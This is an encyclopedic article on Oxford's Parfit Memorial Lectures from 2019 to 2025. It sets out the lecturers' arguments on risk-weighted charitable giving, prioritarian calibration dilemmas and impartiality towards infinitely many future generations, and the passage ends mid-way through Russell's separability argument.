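# The Parfit Memorial Lectures at Oxford, 2019 to 2025

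## How the series began and who gave the lectures

The Parfit Memorial Lecture is a public philosophy lecture at the University of Oxford in memory of the moral philosopher Derek Parfit. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), an Oxford research institute that studied how to do the most good with limited resources, started the series in 2019. Between then and 2025, six philosophers spoke on risk in charitable giving, equality between generations, the moral weight of people in the distant future, caution under uncertainty, and duties when a choice determines who will exist. GPI closed at the end of July 2025. The Uehiro Oxford Institute, the university's centre for practical ethics, now continues the lecture, according to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy in *The Parfit Memorial Lectures*.

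### Parfit and the institute

Parfit (1942–2017) trained as a historian before he turned to philosophy, and he worked at All Souls College, Oxford, from 1967 until his death. In *Derek Parfit*, a memoir for the British Academy, his friend the philosopher Jonathan Dancy (2020) ranks him among the few most respected moral philosophers of his time, a standing he owed to *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The last part of that book concerns people who do not exist yet. Suppose one policy would bring one set of people into existence, and another policy would bring about an entirely different set. Neither policy is then worse for anybody, and Parfit asked how one of them could still be the worse policy. He also asked whether a vast population with lives barely worth living might be better than a small one with excellent lives. He named this result the Repugnant Conclusion and, in Dancy's view, never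 found a way to avoid it. He submitted a last paper on these problems on 1 January 2017 and died early the next morning.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened in 2018, about a year later. According to its *History of GPI*, it brought together philosophers, economists and psychologists to work on unresolved questions that matter to people trying to do the most good, and aimed to get other academics, who had mostly neglected those questions, to work on them too. The philosopher Hilary Greaves explained this purpose at the first lecture (transcript in Global Priorities Institute, 2019). She said the important word was "finite", because people don't have the resources to solve every problem in the world and have to decide which to take on.

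Parfit died before the institute existed, but Greaves presented him as someone who would have been "a very natural collaborator", because he was sympathetic to effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and then tries to do it. Dancy's memoir gives her some support. Parfit first took visiting posts at American universities to pay for his expensive photography, but later also to give more to charity. In 2022 Greaves gave a further reason for naming the lectures after him: Parfit had combined academic work of the highest quality with questions that bear on important practical decisions.

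Parfit might have found some of the lectures trying. He had hated logic as an undergraduate, and he told Dancy that he had a kind of blindness to symbols. Buchak began the series with graphs of probability against value, Stefánsson presented consequences of theorems, and Russell worked through tables of fractions.

### The aim and the format

The stated aim of the lectures was to encourage academic philosophers to work on "global priorities research". The Global Priorities Institute's announcement of the first lecture, *Parfit Memorial Lecture* (2019), referred instead to topics of high priority "from the point of view of global prioritisation", though Greaves used the shorter name in her introduction that day. The institute's *Parfit Memorial Lecture 2021* (2021) also used the shorter name, and defined it as using evidence and reason to find the most effective ways to improve the world.

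That description would also cover much ordinary policy research. Greaves gave a narrower definition when she introduced the second lecture. She described global priorities research as research that bears especially directly on the decisions of an impartial agent, meaning someone who wants to do the most good and gives no special weight to their own family, country or century. Lectures on fairly abstract questions fell within the series' aim because such a person, when deciding how to spend money, has to know whether a gain to the badly off counts for more than the same gain to the well off, and whether a slim chance of a great good is worth more than a modest good that is nearly certain.

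Each event had roughly the same format, with a late-afternoon lecture followed by questions from the audience. In 2019 the questions lasted half an hour, with drinks afterwards. In 2022 Russell spoke for an hour and answered questions for another hour, but GPI recorded only the talk. The first three speakers also each held an hour-long discussion the next day. GPI encouraged graduate students to attend, and in 2021 and 2022 it also opened the discussion to all members of the Philosophy Faculty.

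### The six lectures

GPI held the lectures in several venues. Buchak spoke in the Manor Road Building, where that year's economics lecture was also held. Russell spoke in the Old Library of All Souls, Parfit's college, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Parfit Memorial Lecture 2022* (2022). The next lecture was at St Anne's College, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Parfit Memorial Lecture 2023* (2023), as was the one after it. The last was at Pembroke College.

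| Date | Speaker and affiliation at the time | Title | Venue | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2019 | Lara Buchak, University of California, Berkeley | Should effective altruism focus on global health or existential threats? | Seminar Room C, Manor Road Building | Video, transcript; related paper in *Utilitas* (2023) |
| 14 June 2021 | Orri Stefánsson, Stockholm University and Swedish Collegium for Advanced Study | Should welfare equality be a global priority? | Online | Video, transcript; paper written with Jacob Nebel |
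| 16 June 2022 | Jeffrey Sanford Russell, University of Southern California | Problems for Impartiality | Old Library, All Souls College, and online | Video, transcript, handout |
| 13 June 2023 | Katie Steele, Australian National University | Reasons and Caution in Moral Deliberation | Tsuzuki Lecture Theatre, St Anne's College, and online | Video, abstract |
| 12 June 2024 | Theron Pummer, University of St Andrews | Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem | Tsuzuki Lecture Theatre, St Anne's College, and online | Video, abstract; GPI working paper |
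| 16 June 2025 | Jacob Nebel, Princeton University | The Procreation Asymmetry: Some Puzzles | Pichette Auditorium, Pembroke College | Video, abstract; written summary |

Stefánsson presented results that he and Nebel had already proved in *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution* (Nebel and Stefánsson 2021), which the journal *Economics & Philosophy* published in 2022. Buchak's paper, "How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?", appeared four years after her 2019 lecture, and its title is almost word for word the question she had put to her audience. For the last lecture, the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *The 2025 Parfit Memorial Lecture* (2025) links to a video and a blog post. In the post, *2025 Parfit Memorial Lecture*, the doctoral student Paul Heller (2025) writes that the event was on a Friday, but 16 June 2025 was a Monday.

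Although the series was called annual, no lecture took place in 2020. Stefánsson gave the 2021 lecture by video link. In June 2022 Greaves welcomed the audience to the "third, not quite annual" lecture and said that everybody probably knew the reasons for the break, evidently the Covid-19 pandemic. The transcript mistakenly dates the break to 2022.

GPI announced Russell's lecture as "Problems for Intergenerational Equity", and the Faculty of Philosophy still lists it under that title, but the published transcript is titled *Problems for Impartiality* (Russell 2022). The abstract defines intergenerational equity as the claim that benefits to future generations count for just as much as benefits to people alive today. Impartiality is the wider claim that, among people who are equally well off, a given benefit is just as good whoever receives it, wherever and whenever that person lives. The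 lecture concerns impartiality, so the later title is the accurate one.

Many of the speakers had worked together or knew one another. Nebel, who gave the sixth lecture, co-wrote the paper on which the second was based, while he and Russell taught at the same university. Steele and Stefánsson wrote a book together on reasoning about possibilities that nobody has thought of yet. Pummer had edited a volume on the philosophy of effective altruism with Greaves, who had known Russell since they were graduate students at Rutgers University. As a result, the lectures share many assumptions, above all that precise and often numerical models are a good way to approach moral questions.

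Four of the six lecturers started from Parfit's ideas. Stefánsson examined what Parfit called the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Russell tried to refute a principle that Parfit had defended forcefully. Pummer offered a solution to Parfit's non-identity problem, the puzzle about policies that determine who will exist, and Nebel modelled his puzzles on another of Parfit's paradoxes, about adding people to the world. Buchak and Steele lectured on risk and drew on Parfit's work less directly.

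They also asked different kinds of questions. Stefánsson and Russell asked only which outcomes are better than others, and Stefánsson expressly left open how that bears on what anyone should do. Pummer and Nebel asked what people are morally required or permitted to do. These questions are distinct because someone can accept that a world with more happy people is better and still deny that anyone has a duty to bring it about.

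### The Atkinson Memorial Lecture

GPI ran a companion series for economists with Oxford's Department of Economics. It began in 2018 and commemorates the economist Sir Tony Atkinson. In the philosophy series, Stefánsson tested a formula for weighing welfare in 2021 that also bears his name, the Atkinson social welfare function.

Two of the economics lectures come close to Russell's subject. Marc Fleurbaey of Princeton spoke on 11 June 2019 about the value of far future generations. His abstract, in *Atkinson Memorial Lecture 2019* (Department of Economics, Oxford, 2019), begins by objecting that the usual economic methods give very little importance to anything a century or more away. Christian Gollier of the Toulouse School of Economics addressed the same problem on 9 June 2023, asking how steeply to discount climate damage in the distant future when so much about that future is unknown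 (*Atkinson Memorial Lecture 2023*, Global Priorities Institute, 2023).

The lectures between those two ranged more widely. Charles I. Jones of Stanford spoke online on 17 June 2021 about the past and future of economic growth. He lists the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) will do the work of researchers among the forces that might speed growth up, in the Oxford Department of Economics' *Atkinson Memorial Lecture 2021* (2021). On 13 June 2022, Ingela Alger, also of Toulouse, argued against the common reading of "survival of the fittest". Natural selection favours people with some moral and altruistic concern, according to her summary in the Global Priorities Institute's *Atkinson Memorial Lecture 2022* (2022).

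The last two were about AI. On 16 May 2024, in *Reclaiming humanity in the age of AI*, Daron Acemoglu (2024) argued that two things threaten human agency, which is people's ability to make decisions that shape their own lives. One is a growing emphasis on analytical skill and college education as the measure of talent, and the other is digital technology that sidelines people. Jeffrey Ely of Northwestern University gave "Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence" on 18 June 2025, two days after Nebel's lecture, according to the Oxford Department of Economics' *Atkinson Memorial Lecture 2025* (2025).

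### Welfare, longtermism and expected utility

Welfare is the simplest of three terms that recur throughout the philosophy lectures. Stefánsson (2021), in *Should welfare equality be a global priority?*, defines it as how well a person's life is going for that person. Welfare is not the same as income. In one example, Stefánsson assumes for simplicity that two people's welfare rises in step with their earnings, but he adds that this is presumably false for most people. Welfare can also be negative. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, treats suffering as negative welfare and happiness as positive.

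Stefánsson assumes that one can measure welfare fairly precisely, and his argument depends on this. The claim that a policy reduces a generation's welfare by less than 10 per cent requires a scale with a meaningful zero, like the scale for weight. Some theories of fair distribution need only a scale on which differences are meaningful, so that one can say that Ann would gain more than Bob would lose without saying that Ann has twice Bob's welfare.

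Longtermism is the view that people who want to do as much good as possible should give priority to actions that affect the very distant future. Russell quotes a strong version from Greaves and her colleague William MacAskill, who write that one can often begin by ignoring the first hundred or even thousand years of an action's effects, because "Short-run effects act as little more than tiebreakers." The argument for longtermism starts from the principle of impartiality, that a person living thousands of years from now counts for as much as a person living today. There may be vastly more people in the distant future than there are now, so together they count for vastly more. Russell thought the principle worth attacking because the argument depends on it.

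Nobody can be sure what an action will do in a thousand years, or even whether a charity's next project will succeed. Comparing such actions takes some rule for combining the value of what might happen with the chance that it will. The standard rule is to maximise expected utility, where utility is a number that stands for how good an outcome is. One multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Buchak's illustration was a gamble with three equally likely outcomes, worth 1, 2 and 3:

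(1/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 2) + (1/3 × 3) = 2

A guaranteed 2 also has an expected utility of 2, so by this rule the gamble and the sure thing are equally good. By the same rule, a remote chance can be better than a sure thing if the prize is large enough. One chance in a thousand of an outcome worth 5,000 has an expected utility of 5, which is better than a certain 4. Efforts to prevent human extinction often resemble that long shot, while programmes to improve health in poor countries are more like the certain 4. Many people would still choose the guaranteed 2 over the gamble and the certain 4 over the long shot. According to orthodox decision theory, it is a mistake to prefer the guaranteed 2 to the gamble if the numbers capture everything that is good about the outcomes, but Buchak denies this.

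## 2019 and 2021: risk in charitable giving, and equality between generations

Buchak denies it because she thinks utilities and probabilities do not settle how to choose. Someone may know how good and how likely each outcome would be and still have to decide how much the worse possibilities should count against the better ones. In the Global Priorities Institute's transcript of the 2019 lecture, she describes this as a trade-off between two virtues. Prudence means making sure that things don't go too badly, and venturesomeness means keeping some chance that they go very well. She thinks rational people can balance the two differently.

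### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak's theory keeps utilities and probabilities and adds a function, r, that represents a person's attitude to risk. To value a gamble, one starts from its worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. The function runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never falls as p rises. The gamble on 1, 2 or 3 guarantees 1, offers one more unit with probability 2/3, and offers a further unit with probability 1/3. Its value is therefore

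1 + r(2/3) + r(1/3)

If r(p) = p, this comes to 2, which is the expected utility. If r(p) = p², it comes to 1 + 4/9 + 1/9, or about 1.56, so the guaranteed 2 is better. With this choice of r, a gamble is worth the average of the worse result from two independent plays. A person is risk-averse if r is convex, like p², so that less likely improvements count for proportionally less. If r is concave, the person is risk-seeking.

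Orthodox theorists can explain why people turn down fair bets on money, because a second thousand pounds usually does someone less good than the first. That explanation doesn't work here, since the numbers already measure how good the outcomes are.

In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2024) illustrates the theory with a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. In a lottery with 100 tickets, people tend to prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble that pays $1 million on 89 tickets, $5 million on ten and nothing on the last. But they also tend to prefer $5 million on ten tickets to $1 million on eleven. In both cases the riskier option gives up $1 million on one ticket to gain an extra $4 million on ten others, so nobody who maximises expected utility can have both preferences. With r(p) = p², the theory allows both if, for example, $5 million is twice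 as good as $1 million.

### Splitting donations between charities

Buchak first applied the theory to the common habit of dividing donations among several charities, which puzzles economists. If a charity saves lives in proportion to the money it receives, and the hundredth life matters as much as the first, the best place for the first dollar is also the best place for the last. Someone who maximises expected utility therefore has no reason to split their donations.

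In her example, a donor has two dollars to give to charities A and B, each of which does either 1 or 3 units of good per dollar. Suppose that each charity has an even chance of doing 3, independently of the other. Giving both dollars to one charity yields 2 or 6 units. Giving a dollar to each yields 2, 4 or 6, with 4 the most likely. Both plans have an expected utility of 4, but with r(p) = p², giving everything to one charity is worth 3 and splitting is worth 3.25. If B's good result were only 2.8 per dollar, splitting would still be worth about 3.18, more than the 3 from giving everything to A.

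The advantage of splitting a donation disappears if both charities succeed or fail together, and it grows if one tends to succeed where the other fails. If only one charity protects against a particular danger, a risk-averse donor may do best to give everything to it. If everybody else gives to A, a donor who cares about the overall result should give to B. Buchak's advice is therefore mainly about how donors as a group should spread their money.

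Uncertainty aversion is a separate attitude that applies when the probabilities themselves are unknown. In the model Buchak used, the donor calculates the expected utility under the most pessimistic and the most optimistic plausible probabilities, then takes a weighted average of the two. An uncertainty-averse donor gives the pessimistic figure more weight. Suppose each charity's chance of success is between 25 and 75 per cent. Giving everything to A then has an expected utility between 3 and 5. If the two chances must add up to 100 per cent, perhaps because the charities rely on rival scientific theories, splitting has an expected utility of exactly 4. If the chances don't constrain each other, splitting doesn't reduce the uncertainty. Buchak's *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (2023) develops both arguments, using "ambiguity" for what the lecture called uncertainty.

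### Insurance, health and lottery tickets

Buchak's title question was whether to fund global health or to fund work on existential threats, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. She divided the second option into "existential insurance", which lowers the chance of a catastrophe such as nuclear war, and "existential lottery tickets", which raise the small chance of something wonderful, such as settling other galaxies. She then supposed that both had the same expected utility as a health programme, such as distributing mosquito nets, to see how attitudes to risk and uncertainty would affect the choice.

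The numbers below are illustrative. Catastrophe has a utility of −200 and triumph a utility of 200, each with a probability of 5 per cent. Otherwise, utility stays at 0. The risk-averse giver uses r(p) = p². The uncertainty-averse giver thinks that each existential programme may shift the probability by between zero and two percentage points, and puts three-quarters of the weight on zero.

| Programme | Effect | Gain in expected utility | Gain for a risk-averse giver | Gain for an uncertainty-averse giver |
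|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Adds 2 whatever happens | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Existential insurance | Cuts the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 4% | 2 | 3.82 | 1 |
| Existential lottery ticket | Raises the chance of triumph from 5% to 6% | 2 | 0.22 | 1 |

Insurance improves the worst cases, which matter most to the risk-averse, while the lottery ticket improves the best cases. When expected utilities are equal, risk aversion therefore favours insurance, even over the health programme, which is sure to work. Only uncertainty aversion can rank the health programme first. For a giver with both attitudes, the ranking depends on which is stronger. On the numbers above, insurance is worth 1.92, slightly less than the health programme, but its value rises to 2.56 if the weight on the pessimistic figure falls to two-thirds.

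The comparison assumes that no outcome is infinitely good or bad. Otherwise either existential programme would beat the health programme, however small its chance of success. Buchak suggested that people who think humanity's survival has infinite value could compare the programmes over a limited period.

### Choosing on other people's behalf

The argument so far shows only what follows from each attitude to risk. Buchak also argued that, when people choose for others whose attitudes they don't know, they should be as risk-averse as a reasonable person could be. Suppose you are playing basketball with an acquaintance who hurts his shoulder, and you can't tell whether he has a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm but would mildly relieve a pulled muscle. You might reasonably choose either for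 yourself, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for him.

She supported this by considering what each party could say afterwards. If you apply ice and the problem turns out to be a spasm, you can justify yourself by pointing to the agony that heat might have caused. But if you apply heat and cause that agony, you can't defend yourself by saying that heat might have brought relief, because he never agreed to the risk. Tastes are different, since someone buying ice cream for a friend has no reason to treat chocolate as the default.

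Buchak concluded that choices mainly affecting people who will live centuries from now should be very risk-averse, because nobody knows those people's attitudes to risk. Mogensen reports that Buchak thinks caring about the worse half of the possibilities five times as much as the better half is close to the limit of reasonable risk aversion. For someone with that attitude, an even chance of 0 or 100 is worth about 17. In a related essay, *Weighing the risks of climate change*, Buchak recommends giving extra weight to the worse consequences of climate policy while still counting the better ones, so that the costs of precaution also matter.

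She did not extend the argument to uncertainty. The injured man could complain that you took too big a risk, but she saw no similar complaint against using the middle of a range of probabilities instead of the most pessimistic figure. She thought choosing a probability concerns what to believe, while risk aversion concerns how much a possible result should matter once its probability is settled. She therefore recommended being risk-averse and uncertainty-neutral, which puts insurance first, health second and the lottery ticket last. This ranking holds only when expected utilities are equal, so a sufficiently effective health programme could beat insurance. She called the conclusion tentative, and in the 2023 paper she left open whether givers should use their own attitudes, those of the people they help, or some objective standard.

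### Objections to Buchak

Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, draws the opposite conclusion about choosing for others. He argues that people may be risk-averse about their own welfare but should maximise other people's expected welfare, so risk aversion gives them no reason to split donations. Steele also argued against treating risk aversion as a moral reason in her 2023 lecture.

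Another objection is that the theory makes little difference in the long run. Over a lifetime people face many gambles, and good and bad luck tend to cancel out. With r(p) = p², a hundred independent plays of the gamble on 1, 2 or 3, taken together, are worth about 1.95 each, close to the expected value of 2. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that Buchak's theory therefore gives nearly the same advice as expected utility theory, at least if rational people judge whole courses of action and not single choices. Wilkinson (2021), in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, defends theories like Buchak's against arguments of this kind. Also, luck tends to cancel out only over many independent gambles, and humanity has only one future.

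In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, published in *The Monist* in 2024, Pettigrew (2022) accepts much of Buchak's view and argues that it can lead a donor to prefer a charity that brings humanity to a painless end. In his model, a long happy future has a utility of 10¹⁹ and a probability of one in 100,000. A long miserable future is just as bad as the happy one is good, and a hundred times less likely. Preventing extinction raises both probabilities in proportion, so it is clearly worthwhile on expected utility. With r(p) = p², the happy future's weight falls to one in ten billion, while the miserable future's weight roughly doubles to two in ten million. The miserable future then outweighs the happy one, which makes extinction preferable. The result doesn't require extreme caution, since it holds for any r(p) = pᵏ with k above 1.5, and a person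 with k = 1.5 would swap an even chance of 100 or nothing for a certain 36.

This reverses Buchak's ranking because extinction is the worst outcome in her example, while in Pettigrew's, preventing extinction keeps a worse one possible. He does not say whether people should accept the conclusion or reject one of the premises. He also thinks Buchak's default is too strict, since it would forbid taking a risk on someone's behalf even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that they would object. He would instead give extra weight to the more risk-averse of the people affected, and only when someone might be harmed.

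Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains such cases better. This duty would also explain the choice of ice. Nobody objects to giving someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, although the recipient may well be risk-averse. On extinction, they point out that people can work directly against the things that would make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism. Trying to end humanity would probably involve violence and might make a miserable future more likely.

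They also raise a difficulty about whose attitudes to risk to use. Suppose a woman can have a child now or a different child later. The first would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. The second would be sure of a satisfactory life, and would grow up bold. The cautious child's attitude favours having waited, while the bold child's favours having taken the gamble, so whichever child she has, that child's attitude implies that she should have made the other choice.

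Mogensen thinks that respect for people's attitudes leads away from Buchak's conclusion even before such cases arise. Suppose two people have the typical preferences in Allais's puzzle. One policy gives the first person a certain $1 million and the second person $5 million on ten tickets. The other gives the first person the riskier gamble and the second person $1 million on eleven tickets. Both people prefer the first policy. Yet if the tickets match up suitably, the two policies pay the same sums on every draw and differ only in who receives them, so someone who cares only about how good the outcomes are should be indifferent. Respecting the two people's attitudes means adding up what each person's own prospects are worth to them, instead of applying caution to the total. Choices about humanity's survival involve many people who will exist only if things turn out a certain way, and their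 prospects can't be valued like this because nobody can say how good or bad it is for them if they never exist.

I find this the most damaging objection because it lets us accept the moral idea behind the basketball example and deny only that it extends to the distant future.

 

Buchak (2026) later argued in a July talk that choosing a risk for another person is closely tied to distributing benefits and burdens across people.

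### Two ways to favour the worse off

Stefánsson spoke in 2021 about the distribution of benefits. He began with two generations of equal size, which will be equally well off if nothing is done. The earlier generation can make an investment that lowers its own welfare by less than 10 per cent and gives the later one an unlimited gain. He expected most people to agree that the investment would make things better if the earlier generation was already comfortable. He claimed that anyone who agrees, and who also holds one of the two leading theories that favour the worse off, must give up a reasonable dislike of small inequalities.

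Prioritarians, who hold Parfit's priority view, convert each person's welfare w into a moral value f(w) and add up the results. The function f rises with welfare, but by less and less. Rank-weighted egalitarians rank people from best off to worst off and multiply each person's welfare by a weight that is larger for people who rank lower. If everybody else becomes poorer, the importance of helping Bob stays the same for a prioritarian but may change for an egalitarian, because Bob's rank may change. Neither theory counts making the better off worse off as an improvement if nobody benefits.

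The egalitarian formula has the same structure as Buchak's, with people in place of possible outcomes, and Nebel and Stefánsson note that she has used her theory of risk to defend it. Their own argument also draws on work about risk, a proof by the economist Matthew Rabin that people who maximise expected utility and turn down small bets at every level of wealth must also turn down extremely favourable large ones.

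### The calibration dilemma

Stefánsson illustrated the dilemma with Ann and Bob, whose welfare rises in step with their income. They can have £20,000 a year each, or Ann can have £20,200 and Bob £19,820. The unequal option gives Ann 1 per cent more and Bob 0.9 per cent less, and adds only £20 to the total. Many people who favour the worse off would choose the equal split.

The lecture concentrated on the Atkinson function, a popular version of prioritarianism:

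f(w) = w^(1−δ) / (1−δ)

Here δ is a positive number other than 1, and a higher δ gives more priority to the worse off. Preferring equality for Ann and Bob requires a δ of at least about 11.1. At that value, leaving out a constant factor, a person with welfare w contributes −1/w^10.1 to the total. If two people each have welfare 1, the total is −2. If one of them then loses 8 per cent, that person's contribution falls to about −2.32. The other person's contribution approaches zero as their welfare grows but never reaches it, so the total stays below −2 however much they gain. The same holds for populations of any size, so a prioritarian who chose equality for Ann and Bob must reject an 8 per cent loss for half the population even when the other half would gain without limit.

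The transcript gives the loss in the small case as 0.1 per cent. It should be 0.9 per cent, the figure that fits both the income example and the corresponding result in the paper.

Other versions of prioritarianism face a similar problem, though the argument requires a preference for equality at many levels of welfare, not just one. Suppose someone would always refuse to take half a unit of welfare from one of two equally well-off people to give the other a whole unit. Each further unit must then have less than half the moral value of the one before. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on never exceeds 2, no gain, however large, can be worth more than twice its first unit.

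A prioritarian could reply that there is a limit to how much value one person's welfare can have. Nebel and Stefánsson answer that the limit itself is easier to accept than how small a loss is enough to outweigh any gain. The result is also sensitive to the starting judgement. If Bob would lose 0.95 per cent instead of 0.9, a preference for equality rules out unlimited gains only when the other half would lose about 20 per cent. At 0.99 per cent the problem nearly disappears, but by then the preference for equality is very weak.

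Egalitarians avoid this argument because their weights depend on rank, not on the level of welfare, but they face another. Suppose that, for each pair of neighbours in the ranking among the worst-off 10,000 people in a population of a billion, there is some case in which equality between them is better than one gaining 1 unit while the other loses 0.9. Each person's weight can then be at most nine-tenths of the weight of the person just below. Over 10,000 ranks the weights shrink to almost nothing, so a loss of 2 units for these 10,000 people outweighs a gain of 6.76 × 10⁴⁴⁹ units for everybody else. Egalitarians can choose weights that shrink more slowly, such as the standard Gini weights of 1, 3, 5 and so on, but those meet the condition about neighbours only among the very best off.

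### Trouble for utilitarians, and the ways out

Utilitarians, who add up welfare without weights, might welcome these results, but the same mathematics applies to the way many of them explain why unequal wealth is bad. They appeal to diminishing marginal utility, the fact that an extra pound does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. Here money takes the place of welfare, and welfare takes the place of moral value.

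Suppose a utilitarian thinks, solely because of diminishing marginal utility, that it is better for Ann and Bob to have £100,000 each than for Ann to have £101,000 and Bob £99,500, and judges similar cases the same way at every lower level of wealth. That utilitarian must also think it better for them to have £75,000 each than for Ann to have £17 trillion and Bob £67,000. Stefánsson accepted that equality might be better in the second case, since someone so rich could have dangerous power over everyone else. But that power depends on how Ann's wealth compares with other people's, and diminishing marginal utility concerns only how much each pound benefits its owner. Utilitarians can still object to large inequalities on political or social grounds, but they lose a simple explanation of why small ones seem bad.

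Stefánsson offered three responses: give almost no priority to the worse off when little is at stake, accept extreme priority when much is at stake, or reject both theories. The first leaves the theories with little of their advantage over utilitarianism. He expected few effective altruists to choose the second, because many of them care about making very good lives possible in the future. In the paper, he and Nebel hope for a better theory but are pessimistic about finding one. If the dislike of small inequalities turns out to be unreasonable, they would bet on utilitarianism.

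He found another reply harder to answer, which is that perhaps each society or generation should have its own welfare function. Judgements about inequality within a society would then not determine judgements about inequality between societies. This doesn't suit prioritarians who follow Parfit, because they think what matters is how badly off a person is, whatever society that person lives in. It suits egalitarians better, since they already think that comparisons between people matter and could hold that comparisons within a society matter most. But they would still need a way to compare one generation's loss with another's gain, as in the investment example. According to Stefánsson, giving less weight to the welfare of later generations makes the dilemmas worse.

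## 2022 and 2023: impartiality towards future people, and caution under uncertainty

Few philosophers would give later generations' welfare less weight. The mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey called doing so ethically indefensible, Parfit called it outrageous, and the Oxford philosopher John Broome called it reprehensible. In 2022 Russell set out to defend the practice, or at least to show that the alternatives have more serious problems than most philosophers think.

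Economists routinely discount the future. At a rate of 1 per cent a year, a harm to 99 people today is as bad as the same harm to 100 people next year, and worse than the same harm to 40 billion people in 2,000 years. Russell wanted to defend the view that a benefit of a given size is worth less simply because it comes much later. He thought some other reasons for discounting were sensible too. If people in the future are richer, an extra sandwich will do them less good than it would do us, but that is a reason to discount goods such as sandwiches, not welfare. We also know less about the distant effects of what we do, but the probabilities already account for this, so lowering the value of distant outcomes as well would count the same uncertainty twice.

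That view contradicts impartiality, which implies that a harm to any *n* people is exactly as bad as the same harm to *n* other people who are equally well off, even if they live in the remote future. A parent can accept this and still be right to give scarce medicine to their own child, because impartiality implies only that it would be no worse overall if another child got the medicine.

His examples involve futures with no upper limit on their length. He admitted that such cases might be a pointless distraction, but said they might also be "literally the most important thing in the entire world". Some religions promise an endless afterlife, and our descendants might learn to create new universes. He thought it was too early to give these possibilities a probability of zero. Some of the problems he raised also arise if the future is certain to end but could last for any length of time.

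### The hypermatter problem

In Russell's main example, a disaster has left some "hypermatter" that threatens two planets, Alderaan and Bespin. It will eventually decay and make people suffer, and the longer it takes, the more generations will suffer. You can leave it alone or bury it. Burying it spares one planet, chosen at random, but delays and prolongs the suffering on the other. Every generation on each planet has the same number of people.

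| Probability | Who suffers if you leave it | Who suffers if you bury it | Generations affected, adding both planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Generation 1 on both planets | Generations 2–3 on one planet | 2 |
| 2/9 | Generations 2–3 on both planets | Generations 4–7 on one planet | 4 |
| 4/27 | Generations 4–7 on both planets | Generations 8–15 on one planet | 8 |
| 8/81 | Generations 8–15 on both planets | Generations 16–31 on one planet | 16 |

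The pattern continues for ever, and each probability is two-thirds of the one before.

Two advisers, Dominic and Parvati, disagree about what to do. Dominic compares the plans one possibility at a time. In every row the same number of people suffer under either plan, so by impartiality the results are equally bad. He concludes that burying the hypermatter is no better than leaving it. Write X ≻ Y for "X is better than Y" and X ∼ Y for "X and Y are equally good". Dominic's principle, which Russell called Surely as Good, is then:

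If X and Y turn out equally well in every possible state of the world, X ∼ Y.

Parvati compares the plans one person at a time. Burying the hypermatter cuts the first generation's risk from 1/3 to zero. People in generations 2 and 3 had a risk of 2/9. Now they suffer only if the possibility in the first row comes about and their planet is the unlucky one, which has a probability of 1/6. For generations 4 to 7 the risk falls from 4/27 to 1/9, and everyone later also has their risk cut by a quarter. Her principle is Better for Everyone:

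If X gives every person who will ever live a better prospect than Y does, X ≻ Y.

So Parvati thinks burying the hypermatter is better, and Dominic thinks it isn't. Anyone who accepts impartiality has to reject one of their principles.

This can't happen when the expected number of victims is finite. That number is the sum of everybody's individual risks, so lowering every risk would lower the sum, and the number of victims couldn't stay the same in every possible case. With the hypermatter, the expected number is infinite, even though only finitely many people ever suffer. Multiplying the number of generations in each row by its probability gives 2/3, 8/9, 32/27 and so on, and the terms keep growing.

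Russell thought the problem was especially hard for utilitarians, because a well-known argument for their view, due to the economist John Harsanyi and defended by Broome, relies on both principles. But other theories face it too. In *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, Hong and Russell (2024) replace impartiality with a much weaker assumption, that gains to some people can always make up for a loss to others, though the gains may have to be larger, go to more people, or go to the worst off. Prioritarians can accept this assumption. About risk, Hong and Russell assume roughly that a larger chance of a good thing is at least as good for someone as a smaller chance of the same thing, which Buchak's theory also implies.

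Their example is a hotel with infinitely many guests, split into a red team and a blue team. Each team is divided into groups of 2, 16, 512 and so on, with 2 to the power *n*² people in group *n*. In one game, the hotel tosses a coin to pick a team, then tosses another until it lands heads. If that happens on toss *n*, everyone in group *n* of the chosen team gets a cake. In the other game, everyone in group *n* of both teams gets a cake if the first heads comes on toss *n* + 1. Each guest has the same chance of cake in either game, so the games are equally good for everyone. But the one-team game is certain to hand out more cakes. If the first heads comes on the third toss, 512 people get one, compared with 32 in the other game.

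### Separate planets and distant galaxies

Russell then changed the story so that each planet has its own hypermatter and can do nothing about the other's. Considering only Alderaan, burying the hypermatter seems clearly right, because it gives an even chance that nobody on the planet suffers and makes every possible amount of suffering less likely. This reasoning relies on stochastic dominance, the principle that an option is better if it offers at least as high a chance of reaching every level of goodness, and a higher chance of reaching some. The people of Bespin can reason in the same way. But if both planets bury their hypermatter, the result can be the same as in the original example, where the total number of victims didn't change.

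This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. In that case, though, each person harms the other, while here neither planet affects the other at all. The conflict is with separability, the principle that things we can't affect make no difference to which of our options is better. If B stands for whatever is going on elsewhere, the principle is:

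X ≻ Y if and only if X + B ≻ Y + B

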